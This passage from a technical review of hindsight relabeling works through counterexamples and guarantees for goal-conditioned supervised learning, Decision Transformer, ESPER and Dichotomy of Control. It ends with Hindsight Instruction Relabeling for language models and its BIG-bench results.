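Štrupl and colleagues prove the lemma by contradiction, but the same inequalities also imply this cap. In every round, the cap applies to at least one of the goals, whatever the agent had learned before.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The lamp with two goals doesn't satisfy them, because button A can never leave it dark, yet the same averaging caused the decline toward 1/2 there.

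### The two-state example

Štrupl and colleagues' demonstration has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also called 0 and 1. The agent starts in state 0 and takes one action. Each action leads to the state of the same name with probability α and to the other state with probability 1 − α. (The paper's description of action 0 contains a misprint, as its appendix shows.) The agent receives each state as its goal half the time.

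Let α be 0.6. The best policy always takes the action named after the goal and succeeds 60% of the time. Suppose the agent already follows this policy when a round of relabeling begins:

- Half the attempts have goal 0 and use action 0, and the other half have goal 1 and use action 1, so the averaged policy gives each action 0.5.
- For goal 0, Q_A is 0.6 for action 0 and 0.4 for action 1.
- The products are 0.30 and 0.20, so the new policy takes action 0 with probability 0.6 and action 1 with probability 0.4. Goal 1 gives the mirror image.

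The probability of the right action has fallen from 1 to 0.6, and the success rate is now 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.52, compared with 0.5 for choosing at random. In the next round the averaged policy is again half and half, so the policy stops changing. Keeping the older attempts in memory, as GCSL does, makes no difference here because they also average to half and half. An agent that starts out choosing at random rises from 0.5 to 0.52 and then stays there. The ratio r is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, so the cap 1/(1 + r) is exactly 0.6.

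The lower bound doesn't prevent the drop in success rate. After relabeling, 40% of the examples pair a goal with the action that the best policy never takes for it. The logarithm of a zero probability is minus infinity, so the best policy's J_GCSL is minus infinity. The policy that takes the right action 60% of the time has a finite J_GCSL. Training therefore raises J_GCSL while the success rate falls.

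The same arithmetic gives the result for other values of α:

| α | Best possible success rate | Success rate after relabeled imitation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The agent's loss is greatest at α = 0.75, halfway between the two extremes. At α = 0.5 its actions have no effect, so no choice of action can cause a loss, and at α = 1 the environment is deterministic.

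GCSL as Ghosh and colleagues ran it would avoid this particular problem. After an initial period of random actions, their agent always took the action the model rated most probable, whereas in the recursion the agent samples from the model's probabilities. In the example, the right action is still the most probable after relabeling, so always choosing it gives the full 60%.

This escape relies on the goals being equally common. Suppose the agent starts from the best policy but receives goal 0 four times out of five. The averaged policy then gives action 0 a weight of 0.8. For goal 1, multiplying each action's chance of success by its weight gives 0.4 · 0.8 = 0.32 for action 0 and 0.6 · 0.2 = 0.12 for action 1, so the model gives the wrong action a probability of 73%. An agent that takes the model's most probable action uses action 0 for both goals, and its success at goal 1 falls from 60%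 to 40%. Training on its new attempts makes this worse because they all use action 0.

### Undoing the average

Eysenbach and colleagues (2022) reached the same diagnosis without assuming a fixed time limit. They consider tasks of any kind and look at outcomes over the whole discounted future. The chance of a later outcome after an action is that action's Q-value, so a round of relabeled imitation amounts to averaging the policies for all tasks into one, then improving that policy by multiplying it by the Q-values.

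The improvement step never makes the merged policy worse, but even an improved merged policy can be worse than the separate policies the agent had before. In one of their two-task examples, a single round reduces the reward by about 13%. They also proved that in some cases every further round makes the agent worse at some task.

Averaging across tasks does harm when the tasks share states but need different actions there. Eysenbach and colleagues expect this more often with stochastic environments, varied starting states and a wide range of tasks. If tasks lead the agent through different states, there is nothing to average, and if they call for similar actions, pooling the data makes the estimates less noisy.

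An experiment with three actions and three tasks shows how learning one task can worsen the policy for another. Only action 1 can solve the first task. For the third task, action 1 succeeds with probability 0.3 and action 3 with probability 0.4. After one round, the agent always takes action 1 for the first task, and it learns the third task from an average that includes these attempts. Repeated rounds produced the best policy for the first task but made the policies for the other two worse than they were at the start.

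In a navigation task with two goals, the researchers commanded one goal nine times as often as the other. Although they computed every update exactly, the agent failed to learn a near-optimal policy for the rarer goal.

Their correction, normalized outcome-conditioned behavioral cloning, trains a second model π_N(a | s) to predict the agent's actions without knowing the goal. This model learns the averaged policy, so dividing by it leaves only the Q-values, up to a constant. The method multiplies the old policy for the goal by this ratio:

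new policy(a | s, g) ∝ β(a | s, g) · π(a | s, g) / π_N(a | s)

Here β is the policy that collected the attempts and π is the result of ordinary relabeled imitation. In the two-state example with unequal goals, π for goal 1 gives the two actions probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, while π_N gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Dividing π by π_N gives 0.91 and 1.36, which are in the ratio 2 to 3, the same as the true chances of 0.4 and 0.6. An agent that already has the best policy keeps it. For an agent that starts at random, the odds of choosing the right action grow by a factor of 1.5 each round, so the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.69, 0.77 and on toward 1.

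With longer attempts, division alone isn't enough for a proof. The ratio measures how often an outcome followed when the later actions served many different goals, but the agent needs to know how often that outcome follows when it keeps pursuing one goal. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore add a filter that keeps a relabeled attempt only if the old policy would have been about as likely to produce it under the new goal as under the commanded one, with the ratio of the two probabilities between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. A small ε removes most of this error but also discards most of the data.

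Their Lemma 4.1 covers this full version. It requires finitely many states, actions and tasks, and models that fit the data perfectly in every round. In the long run, the policy's value then differs from the best possible by at most

2γε / (1 − γ)²

With the discount factor γ at 0.98, as in the original hindsight experience replay experiments, the bound is 4,900 · ε. When the reward is the chance of reaching an outcome, values never exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.0002. Eysenbach and colleagues left the filter out of their experiments because they found it unnecessary in practice, so the lemma does not cover their results.

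Without the filter, the normalized method converged to the best policy for every task on the three-action problem and learned near-optimal policies for both goals on the navigation task. On GCSL's own five benchmark tasks, it improved the median result by only 3%. When the researchers changed these tasks so that some actions were much more common than others, the median improvement rose to 149%. When they made some goals much more common instead, it rose to 62%. They concluded that the original benchmarks may be accidentally easy for relabeled imitation because their data are close to uniform. This matches what happens in the two-state example to the agent that always takes the most probable action.

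### When randomness is slight

Uniform data are one reason the loop can do well despite the counterexamples. Another is that many test environments are almost deterministic. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, asked what happens to the loop when a deterministic environment's transitions become slightly random. They treated the success rate as a function of the environment's transition probabilities. If this function is continuous at a deterministic environment, a small enough amount of randomness can lower the success rate only slightly.

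They kept the assumptions of the 2022 analysis, namely a finite environment, unlimited data and exact fitting. What they could prove depends on how long the loop runs:

- **After any fixed number of rounds,** the success rate is continuous at every deterministic environment. The policy itself is continuous only in a weaker sense. In the ordinary sense it can jump from the second round onward, although a jump between equally good actions does not affect success.
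- **As the number of rounds grows without limit,** they proved continuity in two special cases. One requires a condition on which combinations of starting state, goal and time limit can occur. The other requires the deterministic environment to have only one optimal policy. For these cases they also gave explicit error bounds and a rate of convergence.
- **For a regularized loop,** which mixes each new policy with uniformly random choice, they needed neither special case. This version closely resembles Online Decision Transformer, a variant of Decision Transformer that goes on collecting attempts while it trains.

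The small examples behave as this analysis predicts, with a loss about as large as the randomness. In the two-state example, each goal has a single best action at α = 1, and when α drops to 0.99 the loss is about 0.01. For the lamp, suppose the user asks for "lit" and "dark" equally often and button B lights the lamp with a small probability p. The repeated loop then settles at a success rate of 1 − p for lighting the lamp, although a rate of 1 is possible.

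However, both examples last a single step. If something unexpected has a 1% chance of happening at each step, only 61% of 50-step attempts pass without a surprise. An environment that looks almost deterministic at each step may therefore not be almost deterministic over a whole attempt, unless the agent can recover from most surprises, as Srivastava and colleagues' agents apparently could.

The guarantee also applies only near deterministic environments. Štrupl and colleagues give an example of a stochastic environment where an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities makes the success rate jump. Without regularization, it is not known in general what happens after unlimited rounds of the loop, even near a deterministic environment.

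## Target returns reached by luck, 2021 to 2023

Decision Transformer, the best-known form of return conditioning, trains once on a fixed dataset, so it avoids the decline that repeated relabeling can cause. Luck can still bias what it learns, because a gamble that happened to succeed gets the same label as a good decision that produced the same return.

### From recorded scores to requested ones

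In 2019, Kumar and colleagues trained a model in a loop that starts each attempt by drawing a target return from a bell curve centered near the highest returns so far. The agent acts on that target, and the model then trains on the relabeled attempt.

They derived the method from an optimization problem. Let τ be an attempt and Z its return. Among all distributions over attempts that stay close to the recorded one, p_data, they look for the one with the highest average return. The solution is

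p*(τ, Z) ∝ p_data(τ, Z) · exp(Z/λ)

where a smaller constant λ favors high returns more strongly. This splits into two parts:

p*(τ | Z) = p_data(τ | Z)

p*(Z) ∝ p_data(Z) · exp(Z/λ)

The agent should reproduce the attempts that earned a given return, and the program should set high target returns more often than such returns occur in the data.

Luck matters when the first of these formulas becomes a policy, because a policy controls only the actions. Kumar and colleagues therefore write the probability of an attempt as the product of the policy's choices, π(a | s, Z), and the environment's transitions, P(s′ | s, a). These transitions don't depend on Z. But lucky transitions are more common among the recorded attempts with high returns than in the environment, so the policy can reproduce p_data(τ | Z) only if the return carries no information about chance events.

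Kumar and colleagues found that another version of their method worked better. This version labels each action with its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the average action in that state. They estimate the advantage by subtracting the state's estimated value from the return that followed the action. The subtraction corrects for how favorable the state was, but the return still comes from a single attempt and includes any luck after the action.

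Decision Transformer dropped the loop. Chen and colleagues designed it for offline learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of records and the agent makes no new attempts. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Each attempt becomes a sequence

R̂_1, s_1, a_1, R̂_2, s_2, a_2, …

where R̂_t, the return-to-go, is the sum of the rewards from step t to the end. The model learns to predict each action from everything before it. To use the model, someone sets R̂_1 to the desired total, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. Chen and colleagues compare the requested return to a prompt, since it selects which of the recorded skill levels the model imitates.

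Decision Transformer matched or beat the best offline value learners on Atari games, simulated locomotion and a key-and-door puzzle. Paster and colleagues point out that the Atari and locomotion tasks are deterministic or nearly deterministic, so these results provide little evidence about how well the method works when outcomes depend on luck.

### Conditions for near-optimal behavior

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, gave the first general guarantee for return conditioning. An attempt has H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, so its return g is at most H. Let f(s) be the return that the user requests from state s, and β the behavior policy. With unlimited data, the model learns

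π_f(a | s) = β(a | s) · P(g = f(s) | s, a) / P(g = f(s) | s)

This is the Bayes identity for relabeled goals with a return in place of the goal. Theorem 1 has three conditions:

1. **Return coverage.** From every starting state, at least a fraction α_f of the recorded attempts earn exactly the requested return.
2. **Near determinism.** Every action in every state has a usual reward and a usual next state, and anything else happens with probability at most ε.
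3. **Consistency.** The requested return falls by the reward received at each step, as it does in Decision Transformer.

The average return that the policy obtains then falls short of the average requested return by at most

ε · (1/α_f + 2) · H²

With a suitable target return, the policy's expected return is also within ε · (1/α_f + 3) · H² of the best possible. In a fully deterministic environment ε is zero, so asking for the best achievable return yields an optimal policy if the data include attempts that earned it.

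The proof compares the environment with a version in which every action has its usual result. The probability that the two differ at some point in an attempt is at most εH, and a difference lowers the return by at most H, which accounts for εH² of the bound. The rest of the bound covers cases where the model picks a sequence of actions that would not earn the requested return in this version. Such a sequence can be labeled with that return only if something unusual happened, and the chance of this is at most ε per step. But the model imitates only the attempts that earned the requested return. If these are a tenth of the data, lucky attempts can be ten times as common among them as in the data as a whole, which is why the bound includes the factor 1/α_f.

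For attempts of 50 steps with a tenth of the data at the requested return, the bound is 30,000 · ε. Since no return can exceed 50, the bound is informative only if surprises are rarer than one in 600 steps.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the conditions as near-deterministic dynamics, expert data and a unique mapping from returns to optimal actions. But the theorem doesn't require expert data. The data can come from a poor behavior policy if that policy earns the requested return often enough.

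Two small examples from Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that a tiny ε doesn't protect the model when lucky returns dominate the label. Let ε be 0.01. In one example, the behavior policy tries both actions equally often:

- Action 1 always pays 0.99.
- Action 2 pays 1 in one case out of a hundred and otherwise nothing.

Only action 2 can earn a return of 1, so a model asked for 1 always takes it and averages 0.01. In this example, the user can solve the problem by asking for 0.99.

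In the other example, no target return makes the model reliably choose the better action. Action 1 returns 1 with probability 0.99, but the behavior policy takes it only 1% of the time. Action 2 returns 1 with probability 0.01 and makes up the other 99% of the data. The products in the formula are equal, 0.01 · 0.99 for action 1 and 0.99 · 0.01 for action 2, so a model asked for a return of 1 takes each action half the time. It averages 0.5 instead of the 0.99 it would get by always taking action 1. The only other return in the data is 0, and a model asked for 0 almost always takes action 2.

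A value learner would handle both examples because it averages over all the outcomes of an action. An existing guarantee for value learners requires neither near determinism nor a well-chosen target return, but it does rely on assumptions about how well the learner's function class can represent values. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare their own guarantee with this one and note that current value learners are often unstable in practice.

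Return conditioning can also do poorly for reasons other than luck. In one of their deterministic examples, good returns are so rare in the data that the model needs around 10^(H/2) attempts to learn from them, where H is the number of steps in each attempt. For 20 steps, that is ten billion attempts. In their experiments on standard benchmark data, value learners beat return-conditioned models on most datasets, even though none of the tasks had random transitions. A poor score for Decision Transformer is therefore not by itself evidence of bias from luck.

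### A gamble against a sure reward

Paster and colleagues built an example in which luck is the only problem. The agent chooses once among three actions, and the behavior policy takes each a third of the time:

| Action | Payout | Average payout | Share of attempts that earned 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | a gamble | −5 | 0 |
| a₁ | 1 or −6, equally likely | −2.5 | 1/3 |
| a₂ | always 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

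Out of 300 attempts, a₂ earns a return of 1 in 100 and a₁ in 50. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore takes a₂ two thirds of the time and a₁ one third, just as the lamp model divided its presses between the two buttons. But here the unlucky outcomes are expensive:

2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · (−2.5) = −0.17

The model loses money on average, although one of its actions always pays exactly what the user asked for. Requesting more increases the average loss. Only the gamble a₀ can pay more than 1, so a model asked for a₀'s winning payout always takes that gamble and averages −5.

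As with the lamp, neither more data nor a larger model changes the one-third share. The trained Decision Transformer came close to the calculated result. With 100,000 recorded steps and the best choice of target return, it averaged −0.02 (standard deviation 0.24 over three training runs).

Advantage labels would not help either. The average payout in the starting state is −2.17, so a₂ and every winning attempt with a₁ get the same label, 3.17. The labels differ only if the program replaces the received return with an average over many attempts with the same action, which requires estimating values.

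Paster and colleagues attribute the failure to the records the model imitates. In the records labeled 1, a₁ always wins, but no policy can make a₁ always win in the real environment.

Evidence from larger applications is harder to interpret. *Multi-Agent Decision Transformers for Dynamic Dispatching in Material Handling Systems* (2024) tested Decision Transformers in a system where chance affects which goods leave storage. The researchers set the target throughput to the median and to 100 or 200 above or below it, and found no clear correlation between target and achieved throughput. Luck in the labels would produce this result, but the dispatching rules that generated the data also made random choices, and the researchers tentatively concluded that these did more harm than the system's random transitions.

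### When can a model deliver what it is asked for?

Paster and colleagues turned their explanation into a general condition. Their Theorem 2.1 covers any label that a program can compute from an attempt, such as a return, a final state or a cluster number. They call a label z consistently achievable if the trained model, when asked for z, produces an attempt with that label every time. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a model that sees the whole history of the attempt. For any label that occurs in the data, it states that z is consistently achievable if and only if

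p(s_t | s_0, a_0, …, a_{t−1}) = p(s_t | s_0, a_0, …, a_{t−1}, z)

at every step, with both probabilities taken from the recorded data. In other words, knowing the label must add nothing to the prediction of the next state for someone who already knows the past states and actions. The gamble violates this, since the label "return 1" reveals that a₁ won.

For the "if" direction, the probability that the model produces a particular attempt is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. The model's action probabilities match those in the recorded attempts labeled z, because the model learned from them. By the condition, the environment's transition probabilities match too. The model therefore produces each attempt with the same probability that the attempt has among the records labeled z. All of those records have the label z, so the model's attempts do too.

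For the "only if" direction, suppose the model achieves z every time. Every attempt it can produce then has the label z, so adding "given z" to a statement about the model's own attempts changes nothing. The paper concludes that adding it to a statement about the recorded data changes nothing either. That doesn't follow, because the behavior policy collected those data and may often miss z.

A model can succeed every time even when the condition fails. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to a left or a right room, each with one button that always opens a door and another that never does. The behavior policy presses the working button 90% of the time in the left room and 50% of the time in the right one. Of the recorded attempts that opened the door, 64% went through the left room (0.9 out of 1.4). The label therefore raises the predicted chance of the left room from 50% to 64%, which violates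 the condition. But a model asked to open the door still presses the working button in either room, so it always succeeds.

The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. A chance event prevents reliable success when no recorded attempt reached the goal after it, as with a lost gamble. If the records contain a way to the goal from every state that chance can produce, the model can follow it, as Srivastava and colleagues' agents apparently did when they recovered from surprises.

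The theorem also does not show whether a label is worth asking for. In the gambling example, "takes a₀" is consistently achievable but loses 5 on average. Conversely, if the best policy for a goal succeeds only 90% of the time, that goal cannot be consistently achievable, even for a model that has learned this policy.

An earlier version of the theorem used only the current state and action, not the whole history. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample in which only the agent's choices are random. The agent picks 0 or 1 twice, and the second state is the same whatever it picked first. One label covers the attempts (0, 0) and (1, 1), and another covers (0, 1) and (1, 0). A model without memory that is given the first label as its target picks at random both times, so half its attempts have the wrong label. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem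 by adding the history, but they report that models without memory work well in practice.

### ESPER, which averages over similar attempts

The theorem suggests a remedy, which is to replace the return with a label that contains no information about luck. Paster and colleagues' method for finding such labels is called ESPER, short for environment-stochasticity-independent representations. It has three phases:

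1. A neural network reads each recorded attempt and assigns it to a cluster.
2. Another network learns the average return of each cluster.
3. A Decision Transformer trains as usual, except that each step has its cluster's average return as a label in place of the return received.

The difficult part is to form clusters that describe what the agent did but not what chance did. ESPER trains the clustering network against a transition predictor, a network that learns to predict the next state from the history and the cluster c. The clustering network minimizes

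−β_act · log p(a_t | s_t, c) + β_adv · log p(s_{t+1} | s_0, a_0, …, s_t, a_t, c)

where β_act and β_adv are adjustable weights. The second term rises when the cluster helps to predict the next state, so minimizing it removes information about chance events. Putting all attempts into one cluster would satisfy that term perfectly. The first term prevents this by rewarding clusters that reveal which actions the agent took.

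In the gambling example, there is ideally one cluster for each of the three actions. Winning and losing attempts with a₁ then share the label −2.5, and only a₂ has the label 1, so a model asked for a return of 1 takes a₂ every time. Schmidhuber had proposed this kind of label, but ESPER learns it without dynamic programming.

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), an offline value learner that deliberately keeps its estimates low. Besides the gamble, they used two games:

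- **Connect Four.** The opponent plays perfectly, except that it has a 20% chance of failing to place a piece in the rightmost column when it should. The agent can win for certain by playing well, or win quickly by stacking four pieces on the right and hoping that the opponent doesn't block. Half the data come from a near-optimal player and half from one that always stacks on the right. A win pays 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.
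- **2048.** The player slides numbered tiles together, and a new tile appears at random after each move. In this shortened version, the player earns 1 for making a tile of 128 and nothing otherwise. The data mix a trained player with a random one.

The results are averages over three training runs, with the target return that worked best:

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
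| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 in the paper's table, at most 0.2 in its text | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The two Connect Four figures for Decision Transformer can't both be right. The text equates 0.2 with winning 60% of games, which is correct if there are no draws. When the researchers replaced the transformer with a simpler network, return conditioning scored 0.24, so the lower figure, 0.2, is more likely to be correct. ESPER scores highest either way, but Decision Transformer beats CQL only if the higher figure is correct.

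In the game 2048, giving the return-conditioned model all 5 million recorded steps instead of 5% of them did not change its performance, while ESPER's results moved closer to the requested values with more data. ESPER's labels were also more useful for control, since changing the target could make it win anywhere from 30% to 80% of its games of 2048, and win or lose at Connect Four as requested.

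Paster and colleagues also tested the explanation by training several versions of ESPER with different settings on the gambling task. The versions whose clusters helped the transition predictor performed worse than those whose clusters didn't, as one would expect from the theorem.

In a deterministic environment there is no luck to remove, so the ideal clustering puts each attempt in its own cluster and ESPER becomes ordinary return conditioning. On nine deterministic locomotion datasets, neither method was consistently better.

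### Dichotomy of Control

Yang and colleagues pursued the same idea but removed the return from the model's input. Their example is a choice between a 1% chance of a return of 100 and a certain return of 10. A return-conditioned model asked for 100 takes the gamble and averages 1. An agent should choose the action with the best average over chance events, but return conditioning in effect picks the best chance outcome as well as the best action.

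In their method, Dichotomy of Control, the model receives a learned code z that summarizes how an attempt continues. An encoder network computes z from the recorded attempt. Let h_t be the history up to and including the state s_t. The training objective is to minimize the average over recorded attempts of

−Σ_t log π(a_t | h_t, z)

subject to two constraints at every step:

MI(r_t ; z | h_t, a_t) = 0

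MI(s_{t+1} ; z | h_t, a_t) = 0

MI is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. The constraints allow z to describe the agent's behavior but not the rewards or next states that happened to follow.

This also rules out a code that lists the agent's later actions. If an agent on ice slips to the left and then steers right, the list would include the steering and so reveal the slip. The code has to describe how the agent tends to respond instead.

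In practice, a penalty on the encoder replaces the constraints. An additional network learns to distinguish the actual reward and next state from randomly drawn ones, with z as one of its inputs. The more z helps the network do this, the larger the penalty.

After training, the program chooses a z by drawing many candidates from a learned distribution, estimating the average return V(z) of each, and giving the model the one with the highest estimate. A network learns V(z) from the returns of all recorded attempts with similar codes, so lucky and unlucky attempts offset each other.

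Theorem 4 guarantees that V(z) equals the average return that the policy really obtains with the code z. Yang and colleagues call this property consistency. The theorem has three conditions:

- The constraints hold exactly.
- Rewards and transitions are as frequent in the data as in the environment.
- The networks fit the data perfectly.

The proof resembles the "if" direction of Theorem 2.1. Under the constraints, rewards and transitions have the same probabilities among the recorded attempts with code z as in the environment. The policy also chooses actions with the same probabilities as in those attempts. Each attempt is therefore as likely under the policy as it is among the recorded attempts with code z, so the average returns are equal.

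Theorem 7 extends the result to models without memory when the environment's next step depends only on the current state and action. A model without memory may combine actions from different recorded attempts, as in the example with two choices of 0 or 1. But the average return depends only on how often each action occurs in each state, and these frequencies stay the same.

Consistency doesn't guarantee optimality. An encoder that gave every attempt the same code would satisfy the constraints, and V(z) would correctly predict the behavior policy's mediocre returns. The method is useful only if the codes distinguish good behavior from bad. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can't combine the good parts of different attempts into a better one, as methods that learn value functions can.

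### How it compares with other corrections

The experiments covered three kinds of task, with five training runs or environment seeds for each.

The simplest test was the two-action problem for which no target return works. The better action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − p but makes up only a fraction p of the data. Yang and colleagues tried values of p from 0.1 to 0.5, with 1,000 samples for each. Return conditioning and imitation of the successful attempts both took each action half the time. Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible average reward for every p (0.9 when p is 0.1). It conditions on a code that can identify the action without revealing whether it was rewarded, which a return of 0 or 1 cannot do.

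In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a grid of ice and sometimes slips sideways. The researchers trained an agent and then collected 100 attempts at each level of slipperiness, replacing some of its actions with random ones. With 30% random actions, all methods did about equally well. With 50%, Dichotomy of Control was ahead at every level of slipperiness. With 70%, Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain imitation of all the data, while Dichotomy of Control still did reasonably well. The correction therefore mattered most where the data were poor, because when most recorded attempts are good, imitating them works regardless of their labels.

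The last group consisted of simulated robots with random disturbances to their actions and a maze with random noise in its rewards. Dichotomy of Control generally did better than Decision Transformer, especially on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid.

The experiments also included a variational autoencoder (VAE), a common way to learn a code for the rest of an attempt. Its training limits the total information in the code. Yang and colleagues object that this treats information about actions and luck alike. A strict limit prevents the code from distinguishing different kinds of behavior, while a loose one lets it include information about luck. On the robot tasks, the VAE also usually improved on Decision Transformer, but it was sensitive to the strength of the limit and failed on an arm-reaching task at one setting. Yang and colleagues gave the VAE the best of three settings on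 each task and used a single setting for their own method, so the comparison didn't favor their method in that respect.

They had two objections to ESPER besides the error in its theorem. One was that it ignores random rewards, since its transition predictor considers only next states. This is less of a problem at least in the version in Paster and colleagues' pseudocode, where the clustering network receives only states and actions. Luck that affects a reward but not later states can't influence the clusters, so phase 2 averages it out.

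A stronger objection to ESPER's labels is that they are still average returns, and two different kinds of behavior can have the same average. Suppose an agent can pass an obstacle safely on the left or on the right, and both routes average 10. A model given a target of 10 has learned from both sets of attempts and, if it has no memory, may start on one route and continue with actions from the other. Dichotomy of Control avoids this when the two routes have different codes.

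However, Yang and colleagues did not run ESPER, and the two papers use different tasks. The results show that removing luck from the label helps, but not which method removes it better.

### What the corrections need

A lucky success and a reliable one leave identical records, so telling them apart requires either a model of what else could have happened or more attempts from a similar situation.

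ESPER and Dichotomy of Control, the corrections for return conditioning, both train a network on next states to detect luck in the label. They also average returns over many attempts.

Paster and colleagues acknowledge that ESPER may fail if its transition predictor is weak. If the predictor can't use the information in a cluster, the clustering network isn't trained to remove that information, so lucky attempts may stay in separate clusters with labels that are too high. Paster and colleagues also warn that training two networks against each other is sensitive to its settings, and that the same data can be clustered in many ways, some of which lead to worse policies.

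Neural networks can pool attempts from similar states, so the data doesn't need exact repetitions. But if each kind of situation occurs only once, the network has no similar attempts to pool. Yang and colleagues' guarantee assumes that every outcome is as frequent in the data as in the environment. After a single attempt, the recorded frequency of whatever happened is 100%, even if it happened by luck.

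## Language models trained on relabeled instructions and ratings, from 2022

ESPER and Dichotomy of Control remove information about chance transitions from the label. Text generation has no such transitions, so hindsight relabeling should be safer for text than for robots or games. Since 2022, researchers have trained language models on their own outputs, paired with instructions or ratings that match what the model wrote. Chance can still affect these methods, but only through the label.

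### Hindsight Instruction Relabeling

Zhang and colleagues introduced Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR) in 2023. HIR treats the prompt as the goal, each token as an action, and the question plus the tokens written so far as the state. The reward measures how well the output fits the instruction, and HIR uses it only to choose the new instruction.

They describe the language model as both the policy and the "world model", because its own output determines the next state. But the only random step is the policy's choice of token.

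HIR alternates between two phases. In the sampling phase, the model answers training questions under the instruction to answer correctly, at a temperature of 1, a fairly high setting that makes its answers vary. In the relabeling phase, a script compares each final answer with the answer key and, if the answer is wrong, changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem". The model trains on all the answers and their instructions for ten passes, then samples again. At test time, it receives only the instruction to answer correctly.

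Zhang and colleagues suggest finer labels. If a learned reward model ranks an output at about 75% of the training data, the new instruction could ask for an answer of that rank.

The training loss has three terms:

L = L_supervise + α · L_contrastive + β · L_entropy

with α = 1 and β = 0.001 in the experiments. The first term is ordinary next-token prediction on the relabeled pairs. HIR also applies it to partial outputs, much as hindsight experience replay relabels single transitions. The program picks a random position i, gives the model the question and the first i tokens of the output, and rewrites the instruction to fit the remainder. The model then has to predict that remainder.

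The second term compares the examples in a training batch with each other. Let P_ik be the log-probability of output i under the question and instruction of example k. Then

L_contrastive = −Σ_i log( exp(P_ii) / Σ_k exp(P_ik) )

This loss is small when each output is much more probable under its own question and instruction than under the others in the batch. It discourages the model from giving the same output regardless of the instruction. On multiple-choice questions, where an output may be just "(A)", the loss lowers the probability of (A) under another question in the batch even when (A) is also the right answer to that question.

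The third term is the negative entropy of the model's output. Minimizing it keeps the model's answers varied, so that the sampling phase doesn't settle on a few outputs too early.

### Twelve reasoning tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested HIR on 12 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. They started from FLAN-T5-large, a language model that had already learned to follow instructions, and used 80% of each task's questions for training and the rest for testing. One baseline was PPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Another, here called filtered imitation, trained only on the right answers. They also reported ordinary fine-tuning, which has access to the correct answers themselves. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

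| Task | Before training | PPO | Filtered imitation | HIR | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking Shuffled Objects (3) | 29.3 | 35.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects (5) | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 61.2 | 17.0 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects (7) | 6.6 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 42.6 | 13.4 |
| Logical Deduction (3) | 33.3 | 57.0 | 86.7 | 91.7 | 90.0 |
| Logical Deduction (5) | 44.0 | 44.0 | 54.0 | 67.0 | 61.0 |
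| Logical Deduction (7) | 49.3 | 43.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| Date Understanding | 35.1 | 90.5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.0 |
| Object Counting | 31.0 | 33.0 | 56.7 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Geometric Shapes | 9.7 | 11.0 | 66.7 | 90.3 | 90.0 |
| Penguins in a Table | 46.7 | 50.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| Reasoning about Colored Objects | 20.0 | 30.0 | 77.0 | 77.8 | 90.0 |
| Word Sorting | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 24.7 |
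| Average | 26.8 | 34.7 | 56.2 | 67.7 | 64.1 |

HIR leads filtered imitation by about 11 points on average and PPO by about 33, though the paper's introduction swaps these two margins. The lead over PPO may be due more to PPO's settings than to relabeling. Zhang and colleagues tried 16 combinations of settings on one task, used the best one for all tasks, and still found PPO's performance "not quite satisfactory".

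The comparison with filtered imitation is more informative because both methods used the same code and settings and differed only in whether they trained on failures. Nearly three quarters of HIR's lead comes from three tasks: Geometric Shapes and object tracking with five and seven objects. But the tracking scores look erratic. A smaller version of the model trained with HIR scored 68.3 with seven objects but 36.8 with five, which should be easier.

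Training on failures probably helps because one network learns both instructions, so what it learns about a question from wrong answers also affects its right ones. With unlimited data and an exact fit, failures would not help, because a model asked for a correct answer would imitate only the outputs with that instruction, the same outputs that filtered imitation keeps. The benefit would matter most where right answers are scarce. On the seven-object task, the untrained model got 93% of the questions wrong, which left filtered imitation with little to copy.

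Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| | Geometric Shapes | Tracking Shuffled Objects (3) | Logical Deduction (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HIR | 90.3 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Without partial outputs | 86.1 | 100.0 | 75.0 |
| Without the entropy term | 47.2 | 100.0 | 48.3 |
| Without label smoothing | 84.7 | 100.0 | 23.3 |

Label smoothing trains the model to leave some probability for tokens other than the recorded one. Like the entropy term, it keeps the probability from becoming too concentrated on one token. On two of the three tasks, then, HIR depended heavily on keeping the answers varied. The ablation did not cover the contrastive term.

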